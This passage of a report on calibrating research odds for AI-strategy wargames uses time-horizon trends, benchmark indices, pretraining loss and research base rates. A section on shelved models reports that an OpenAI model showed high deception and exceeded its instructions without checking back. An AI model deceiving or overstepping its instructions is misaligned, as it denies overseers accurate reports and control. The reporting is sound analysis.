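| Strategic Command, five units with average progress | 0% | 30% | 30% | 100% | – |
| Master of Orion manual, half the base cost each turn | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
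| One die with bonuses for partial results | 33% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| Six-card deck, one draw each turn | 33% | 40% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The amounts invested differ, so the important comparison is how the chance changes along each row. It stays the same only in the running example.

### How the rule affects a team that is behind

Whether past work counts may also affect how teams behave. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, notes that in models with a constant hazard, a firm's earlier research has no influence on what it does next. A technology tree adds stages to the race, so one firm can be ahead of another. In models where each stage has a constant hazard, the firm that is behind invests less than the leader and tends to fall further back. If progress is certain instead of random, the slightest lead makes the other firm drop out at once. *Preemption,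 Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly finds that a follower keeps competing only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

Doraszelski's own model lets the hazard depend on accumulated knowledge as well as current effort, and lets old knowledge fade as staff leave. A firm tends to ease off as its knowledge grows, so the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski argues that some real races look more like this. When the company Celera challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft of the genome in 2000.

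A trailing team that gives up on research might therefore be responding to the dice. These models assume that firms calculate their best strategy perfectly, which no team does in a thirty-minute round, so the effect could be weaker or absent in a game. Intelligence Rising also limits the effect, because a team that has fallen behind can switch its talent from basic research to products but can't leave it idle.

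## Setting thresholds from computing and capability trends

A designer who has chosen a type of rule still needs numbers to put in it. One way to get them is to tie each capability level to a value of some measurement of real AI systems. The designer finds how fast the measurement has been changing, works out when it would reach the value tied to each level at that pace, and converts the date into odds for each turn. Four obvious candidates for the measurement are the time horizon, a capability index, training compute and pretraining loss.

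### Four ways to measure progress

The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks first, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour.

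A GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A game level called "can do a month's work" and based on a 50% horizon would therefore describe AI that consistently fails at many month-long tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, so METR compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge of the project.

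The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard AI tests, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so that models can be compared even if they were never run on the same tests. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The highest score up to early August 2026 was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Steady growth makes the index convenient for spacing levels, since the best score rises about 7 points in a six-month turn. But it would be hard to tell players what a model with a score of 176 can do.

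Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Players often buy computing power, so compute thresholds would connect directly to their choices. However, companies have mostly stopped publishing the figures. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate, so the current value and growth rate at the frontier are unknown.

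Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers calculate this loss, also called log-perplexity, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then averaging over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token to which the model gave a 20% probability adds 1.61 to the total before averaging, and one to which it gave 50% adds 0.69.

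Loss tends to follow scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and its result. A common form is

L = E + A/C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, E is a floor that the loss stays above however much compute is used, and researchers estimate A and α from data. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

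### From a trend to odds for each turn

Suppose a designer defines a capability level as a time horizon of 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, uses the same figure for a work-month. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon must double log₂(167/27) = 2.6 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months.

The date is uncertain because models can land above or below the trend. As a first guess, let the scatter be one doubling, meaning that about two-thirds of the time the true horizon is between half and twice the trend's value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that AI has reached the level by time t is

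P(t) = Φ((t/d − g)/s)

where d is the doubling time, g is the number of doublings still needed, s is the scatter in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After one six-month turn, the trend has risen by 1.67 doublings and is still 0.96 short, which gives a 17% chance. After two turns it is 0.70 doublings past the level, and the chance is 76%.

The second turn's roll should use the hazard, which is the chance that the level arrives that turn if it hasn't already, rather than the cumulative chance. The level has not arrived after one turn in 83% of games, and it arrives during the second turn in 59% of all games, so the second turn's hazard is 59/83, or 71%. The same calculation gives 96% for the third turn.

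The odds rise because the trend moves closer to the level every turn, whether or not the last roll succeeded. A plain die gives the same odds every turn. A 51% chance per turn would also give 76% after two turns, but the chance of arrival in the first six months would be 51% instead of 17%. In a game about whether governments can agree on a treaty in time, players would lose the first turn's negotiations three times as often. Constant odds make more sense for an advance that could come from a sudden insight and that no measurement shows getting closer.

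A facilitator can raise the odds each turn using only a six-sided die. For example, they could require a 6 in the first turn and a 3 or higher in the second, then grant the level automatically in the third. The chance of having reached the level would be 17% after one turn and 72% after two.

The same trend can be used to space out a series of levels. A 40-hour work-week is two months away, while a 2,000-hour work-year is about 22 months away. Going from a week to a month takes about seven months, and from a month to a year about 13 months, so these three levels shouldn't all have the same odds in a technology tree.

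Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always raise the difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling. That supports the calculation here, although a month-long task is far longer than the tasks they studied.

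### How far models stray from the trend

The assumed scatter of one doubling happens to be close to a measured error. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Using 0.9 instead of 1 changes the odds only slightly, to 15% in the first turn and 74% in the second. However, the interval describes how precisely METR could measure one model, on tasks that were becoming too easy, and doesn't show how far successive models stray from the trend.

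Epoch AI's scores give a better idea of that. A straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 has a typical error of 1.2 points, or about one month of progress. If time horizons kept as close to their trend, the scatter would be less than 0.3 doublings, and the work-month level would almost certainly arrive in the second turn, so there would be little point in rolling dice. The 1.2-point error is probably too low, because it leaves out models that set no record and is measured from a line fitted after the scores were known. The scores themselves are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress.

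Errors in the human times could matter more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran METR's analysis with different treatments of those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, this would make the level arrive more than four months earlier or later. The chance of reaching it in the first turn could be as low as 2% or as high as 59%.

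The doubling time has also shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives it as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, the work-month would be 18 months away instead of 9.5.

| Basis for the odds of reaching a work-month | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
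|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months, scatter of one doubling | 17% | 71% | 96% |
| Same pace, scatter from Claude Opus 4.6's interval | 15% | 74% | 98% |
| Same pace, scatter of record-setters on the Epoch index | under 1% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Doubling every 7 months, scatter of one doubling | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Constant odds with a 76% chance after two turns | 51% | 51% | 51% |

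Uncertainty about the pace and the starting point seems to matter much more than the luck of individual releases. If the game has several levels, it would be better to draw the pace and starting point once, before the game, and add only a little randomness for each level. If today's horizon is really 54 hours instead of 27, every later level comes 3.6 months sooner. A fresh roll for each level would lose this shared shift, because early and late arrivals would tend to cancel out.

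### Benchmarks run out and tasks change

METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates had taken people eight hours or less. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set with much longer tasks. To measure a 167-hour horizon directly, METR would need many tasks of about that length, and timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work. AI could reach the level in the worked example, and nobody might be able to confirm it.

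Changing the tasks also makes it harder to judge past forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6's result, Cotra wrote that the year's software forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January guess, but the tasks are harder, so that guess may have been accurate or too low.

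Benchmarks are also limited by the kinds of work they cover. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Models' judgement may be lagging behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI likewise found that the measures on which AI progress had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

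In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from index scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But 33 times is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If a level in the game represents a month of real research work rather than a month-long benchmark task, the designer may need to set the expected date three turns later. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If that continues, three turns would be too few.

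### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

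A game based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a designer had set a level at a loss 0.1 below the trend's current value. AI would have needed four and a half years, or nine six-month turns, to reach it at the old pace, but needs less than eight months at the new one. Even with a scatter of 18 months around the expected date, the designer would have put the odds of such an early arrival at about 1 in 200. Scatter around a trend measures how well the trend fitted the past, so it can't allow for a change in the trend.

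The cause of the break affects what a designer should assume next. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the fast pace should end once that research is used up. The acceleration could last longer if it comes partly from AI's own contribution to research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. Both explanations can be partly true, and a designer can run the game under each.

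The break might also be partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's code sample is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models split text into tokens, which can alter a per-token average. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output.

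Before 2026, AI models had already gained ability without a matching drop in loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and isn't measured by pretraining loss. Players in a game that used loss for its thresholds would have stayed at nearly the same level while real AI systems learned to reason.

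Loss is easier to predict than any particular ability, but players care about abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Loss would also be difficult to compare between labs, because they use different data and split text differently, and labs could manipulate their figures. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z. For a game with rival labs, the time horizon or the Epoch index is a better choice, though both have problems.

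### One lab and the whole field

A trend in the best model's score shows what the whole field achieved while spending, staff, computing power and methods all changed. To set the odds for a research roll, designers need a narrower estimate of how much one lab's chances improve if it spends more. They can't get that estimate from the trend, because there is no record of what would have happened if one lab had spent twice as much and everything else had stayed the same.

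Researchers can isolate part of the effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use nearly the same training methods but different amounts of compute. It fits the relationship

log(time horizon) = constant + β × log(training compute)

If β were 0.5, four times as much compute would double the horizon, which takes 3.6 months on the current trend. This estimate covers only the gain from a larger training run with existing methods and leaves out the new methods that a lab discovers by spending money on research.

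Labs also differ from each other much more than record-setting models differ from the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out on the same day in July 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 on the Epoch index and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, Meta was almost six months behind, or about one turn.

The labs don't speed up together either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks the Epoch index down by company and finds that the field's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. According to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed but was uncertain why. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR considered anything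 from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If METR's guess is right, a lab's capability level should raise its odds on later rolls. nostalgebraist's explanation would instead call for a one-time increase that each lab gets at a different point.

The trend also fits very different rules for how spending affects the odds. Suppose three equal labs compete for the work-month level in the second turn, when the field's chance is 71%. If they share the hazard equally, each has a 34% chance of success. One lab then doubles its spending. If each unit of spending adds the same hazard, that lab's chance rises to 56% and the field's to 81%. If the field's total hazard is fixed and divided among the labs in proportion to their spending, the lab's chance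 rises only to 46% and the field's stays at 71%. A spending race therefore brings advanced AI closer under the first rule, but only changes which lab is likely to get there first under the second.

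## What records of real research say about success rates

A designer might base the odds on how often individual research efforts succeed instead of on a field-wide trend, but most of the available records count something much smaller than a capability level. A researcher can test one idea, such as a new way of scaling the numbers inside a neural network, in a few hours on a single chip. A full training run combines many ideas and can take months. The company then decides whether to release the model, and a lab may need several models to climb one level in a game.

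The success rate of individual ideas differs from the chance of reaching a capability level. Suppose 5% of ideas work, independently of each other, and a lab tests 100 of them in a turn. If a capability level needs one working idea, the lab has a 99% chance of reaching it. If the level needs ten, the chance is 3%. To set a research roll from a success rate for ideas, the designer also has to decide how many ideas a lab tests per turn and how many must work, because no record supplies those two numbers.

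### Published improvements that fail a second test

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of them. The researchers rebuilt each one in a single codebase, starting from a model with 223 million parameters, and kept the training settings fixed. They then compared the variants on language tasks and on English-to-German translation.

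Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or techniques developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions for coding mistakes. Six replied, and all said the code was correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by luck, and graded every version on 12 standard tests. Six modifications beat the original by more than luck would usually explain, seven made no clear difference and six made the model worse.

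Testing 19 things at once makes it likely that a few will appear to help by chance. After a strict correction for this, only two of the six improvements remained statistically significant, and one of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

| What counts as a success | Modifications | Share | Nearest die roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the original by more than ordinary luck | 6 of 19 | 32% | 5 or 6 on a six-sided die |
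| Still better after the strict correction | 2 of 19 | 11% | 10 on a ten-sided die |
| Also trains reliably at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% | 20 on a twenty-sided die |

The first row happens to match the threshold in Intelligence Rising, but a designer could use the same experiment to defend odds of one in three or one in twenty, depending on how they define success. The one modification that passed every test raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points, far short of a capability level.

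These shares could also be too high or too low for research in general. Nearly every modification had already been published with a claimed gain, so a lab's untested ideas probably do worse. But a lab that believed in a modification would tune the training settings for it, which Zhao and colleagues didn't do. They also picked the 19 modifications to cover different parts of the network, and they limit their conclusion to that set.

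### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned, untested ideas, some written by experts and others by a language model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the average overall score of the AI's ideas fell by 1.98 points once someone had tried them, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. Reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective before the work (6.00 against 4.83) but rated them slightly lower afterwards (4.13 against 4.78), though the later difference could be chance. This is a problem for games in which a facilitator sets the odds by how convincing a research plan sounds, because experts doing the same would have given better odds to the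 AI's ideas, which were not rated more effective once tried.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced human researchers with AI. Three AI models each proposed hundreds of ideas for two problems, and an automated system wrote the code and ran the experiments. One problem was to improve a method for training a small model to do mathematics, starting from an accuracy of 48.0%. Ideas that changed the algorithm, rather than its settings, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on which AI proposed them, so the typical idea lowered accuracy. The best algorithmic ideas reached between 60.0% and 67.4%. The best result overall, 69.4%, narrowly beat that of the best student in a Stanford class given the same problem.

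The second problem was to train a small language model faster. The typical algorithmic idea again made things worse, while the best recipe cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1. A dice pool reproduces this pattern fairly well, since most of the dice fail and one success is enough. But the team didn't check whether the winning ideas also work in larger models, where one of Zhao and colleagues' two remaining ideas failed.

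A high success rate may not be a good sign. In another experiment, Si and colleagues trained an AI model to propose ideas by rewarding it when those ideas produced good results. The average result improved, but the best result did not. The model had learned to keep suggesting two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. A game could represent this by letting players choose between safe projects, with good odds and small gains, and ambitious ones that usually fail.

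### How much better AI researchers are

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured efficiency instead of counting successes. Each attempt at its eight AI research problems got 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. An AI model or human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

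The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts. A designer can multiply a human-led project's hazard rate by that figure, which raises a 33% chance of success per turn to 61%. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which gives a chance of 37% to 83%. The conversion also assumes that experiments are the project's bottleneck and that the eight problems, which are deliberately easy to score, resemble a frontier lab's work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

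TasteVal gives no success rate per idea. Its closest measure to a hazard rate is the share of 40-hour runs that still improved after hour 30, which was 21% for GPT-5 and 43% for the more recent Claude Fable 5.1. This share includes runs with any improvement, however small.

None of the solutions was fundamentally new. An AI model classified 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions and found that most followed a known recipe or combined known parts. Some altered a part, but none contained a major component that was missing from the existing literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs didn't contain one either. The human experts didn't invent such a component, so the reason may be that the projects were short. If the 540 submissions were independent, the true rate of such inventions could still be as high as about one in 180. For a technology that depends on a new invention,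 TasteVal shows little more than that the odds per experiment are low.

An AI research agent's estimate of its own odds isn't a safe guide either. *rTaste* (2026), another test of research agents, cites studies in which agents often failed to complete experiments, and others in which they overestimated their chances of success on coding tasks.

### A few large gains and many small ones

In most of the rules described so far, every success is worth one level. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that real gains vary widely. They estimated that training an equally good language model took 3,360 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor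 of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other innovations each reduced computation by a factor of less than 1.5.

If every success in a game cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.5, a lab would need 20 successes to match the gains of the whole period, and the Transformer alone would equal between 14 and 15 of them. Equal steps could give the right average pace without ever letting one lab make a discovery that large in a single turn. To allow for this, a designer could have players roll again after each success for the size of the gain, with most gains small and a rare one worth several levels.

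The odds for that second roll are harder to justify. Gundlach and colleagues studied innovations that had already caught on, so they measured the size of successes, not how often research succeeds. They also extrapolated their largest figures from networks with at most 29 million parameters. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold, and their results leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. One estimate they cite equates the gain from those models to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

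Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply when combined. When the team combined the improvements it had tested on small models, they cut computation by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7. A technology tree that gives the full bonus for every card would exaggerate progress in the same way.

The benefit of the Transformer also grew with scale. In the experiments it needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A lab that tries a great idea on a small budget may therefore see little benefit and drop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in a formula:

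C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 4, capability is 16. Doubling A changes nothing, but doubling T raises capability to 64. A game could work the same way by letting any lab discover a technology but giving the benefit only to labs with enough computing power. Small labs would then have a reason to sell their discoveries or merge.

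### How often a technology jumps ahead of its trend

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020). The group counted a discontinuity as large if a single advance was worth at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend. Of 38 trends, 12 had at least one discontinuity that was both large and robust.

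That is also 32%, and it doesn't support a one-in-three research roll either, because it is the share of trends with a leap at any point in their recorded history, which can span centuries. The rate is about 0.001 per trend per year, so a game that tracked five trends over eight years would have about a 4% chance of including such a leap. AI Impacts also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, and calls its results a loose upper bound. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of those would meet the stricter standard, or 8% of the 50 technologies.

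The definition suits slow technologies much better than AI. The best score on the Epoch index is rising by 14 points a year, so 100 years of progress would be 1,400 points. Even ten years of progress would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A lab that gained two years on its rivals overnight would probably win most games, but AI Impacts wouldn't have counted that gain. Its two AI examples, chess programs and the image-recognition system AlexNet, showed no jump of more than ten years.

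The size of a leap also depends on the curve the researcher expects the trend to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. If their growth was already accelerating towards a limit, as the data for British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Some of the leaps had gradual causes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic. When one did in 1919, the average speed of the fastest crossing roughly quadrupled. Capability levels work the same way, because an AI system can improve a little every month and still unlock a powerful card on one particular day. A designer may therefore not need a special roll to create sudden shocks.

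### Models that disappoint or stay unreleased

A model can fail because it isn't good enough or because the company decides not to release it, and a game needs a separate roll for each. OpenAI, for example, had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

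OpenAI cancelled the launch in September. The company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In a game, OpenAI would have passed its research roll but failed a safety check. The lab would keep the capability and could perhaps use it for its own research, but it would earn nothing from customers. If the facilitator recorded this as a failed research roll, the other teams would think OpenAI was further behind than it was.

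One cancellation isn't enough to set the odds for the safety check. According to Gangwar, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in the same month, so the cancellation rate for September was one model in four. But September stands out only because of the cancellation, and a count over a longer period would give a different rate.

Models that fall short on ability are harder to count. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If gw is right that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, a game with six-month turns should allow even a leading lab to fail four times in a row on one line of research. With three dice and a threshold of 5, that would happen in fewer than one game in 100. These are only the cases that became public, and labs don't publish lists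 of the training runs they start, so outsiders can't work out what share fail.

### What extra effort buys

Returns to research effort determine λ, the exponent that sets how quickly a lab's hazard rate grows with its spending. The best-known evidence on these returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

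Chips needed 18 times the research effort to keep improving at the same pace, probably because the easy improvements ran out. In that case λ could be almost anything. It would have to be zero only if chips had stayed equally hard to improve. The two explanations need different game rules. A low λ makes it wasteful to spend heavily in one turn, whereas growing difficulty means that each new level needs a higher roll or more successes, however a team spreads its spending. In the chip industry, output per researcher fell by about 7% a year. If the same happened in AI research, a lab in an eight-year game would need roughly 70% more researchers by the end to keep up its pace.

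TasteVal provides a small-scale, direct estimate of λ. Jaffe and Sherburn had one model, Claude Opus 5.0, spend more effort thinking while its experiments ran. Total costs rose by 53% and the model became 1.38 times as efficient, which implies a λ of about 0.76 (the logarithm of 1.38 divided by that of 1.53). But the confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from a 14% loss to more than a doubling, so λ could be anywhere from below zero to 1.8. The estimate also covers only extra thinking, not extra staff or chips.

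The λ for extra chips is probably below 1. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer project gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. The automated research by Si and colleagues also suggests diminishing returns to repeated tries. On the mathematics problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its best solution early in a ten-round search, but Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving for longer.

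Staff and computing power may also depend on each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from four leading labs. In their basic model, a lab could make up for scarce computing power by adding researchers, but it could not when they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. In a game, a lab with six units of staff and two of computing power might roll eight dice if the units are interchangeable, with a 96% chance of at least one success. If every experiment needs one unit of each, the lab rolls two dice and its chance falls to 56%.

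The evidence is consistent with a λ anywhere from well under 0.5 up to 1, and perhaps higher for projects that only work above a certain size. The value of 0.5 in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is therefore a reasonable middle choice. With a λ of 0.3, four units of spending give a 46% chance of success in the running example, and a lab that outspends its rival four to one reaches the next level first 60% of the time. With ordinary dice, both figures are 80%, so a designer whose conclusions depend on a spending race should try both ends of the range.

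### A field with real base rates

Drug development has better records. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, examined more than 12,000 decisions about whether drugs moved to the next stage between 2011 and 2020. Of the drugs that entered human trials, 52% passed the first phase, 29% of those passed the second, and 58% of those passed the third. Regulators approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering human trials a 7.9% chance of approval.

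Drug success rates can be measured because nearly all drugs go through the same stages, companies register most trials before the results are known, and a regulator makes the final decision. AI labs, by contrast, divide their projects into stages as they like, can abandon a training run without telling anyone, and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has met its goals. Even with good records, an estimate depends on which projects are used for comparison. About 24% of drugs for blood diseases went from the first trials to approval, compared with only 5% of cancer drugs.

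A designer can still borrow the stages. Suppose an AI project must pass a small-scale test, a full training run and a safety check, each with a two-in-three chance. About 30% of projects succeed, as they would with a single 30% roll. But a team that can stop after a failure pays for 2.1 stages on average instead of three, and a rival's spies might learn that a project has passed its small-scale test while there is still time to negotiate. The two-in-three odds are invented. A designer could replace them with real ones if labs published how many projects they started at each stage and how many went on to the next.

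## Getting the odds from experts and forecasters

AI labs don't publish how many of their projects fail, but some of their researchers and other people who follow the field closely have a good idea, so a designer can ask them. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people who know a subject. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, dates it to the 1960s and 1970s, when analysts used it mainly for decisions about extreme events, such as whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them. Energy researchers later used it to ask how much research spending would improve technologies such as solar cells, which is close to the question behind a research roll.

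### Chances of success at a stated budget

*Advanced solar R&D* (Baker, Chon and Keisler, 2009) draws on experts' assessments of the prospects of new kinds of solar cell. The trade website Reliable Plant reports that the team asked which breakthroughs would lower costs, what might keep a technology from moving from the laboratory into production, and how likely success was on a given funding path. The team then put the answers into a model of the economy and the climate. A game designer could use such answers almost directly. If an expert gives a project a 20% chance of success with a small budget and 40% with a large one, the game can use those odds for small and large investments.

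Experts can disagree about how much funding an approach needs or about whether it can work at all. Baker and Keisler (2011), in *Cellulosic biofuels*, found both kinds of disagreement about ways of turning plants into fuel. The main open question for selective thermal processing was how much funding success would take, while experts disagreed about whether gasification could succeed even with more funding.

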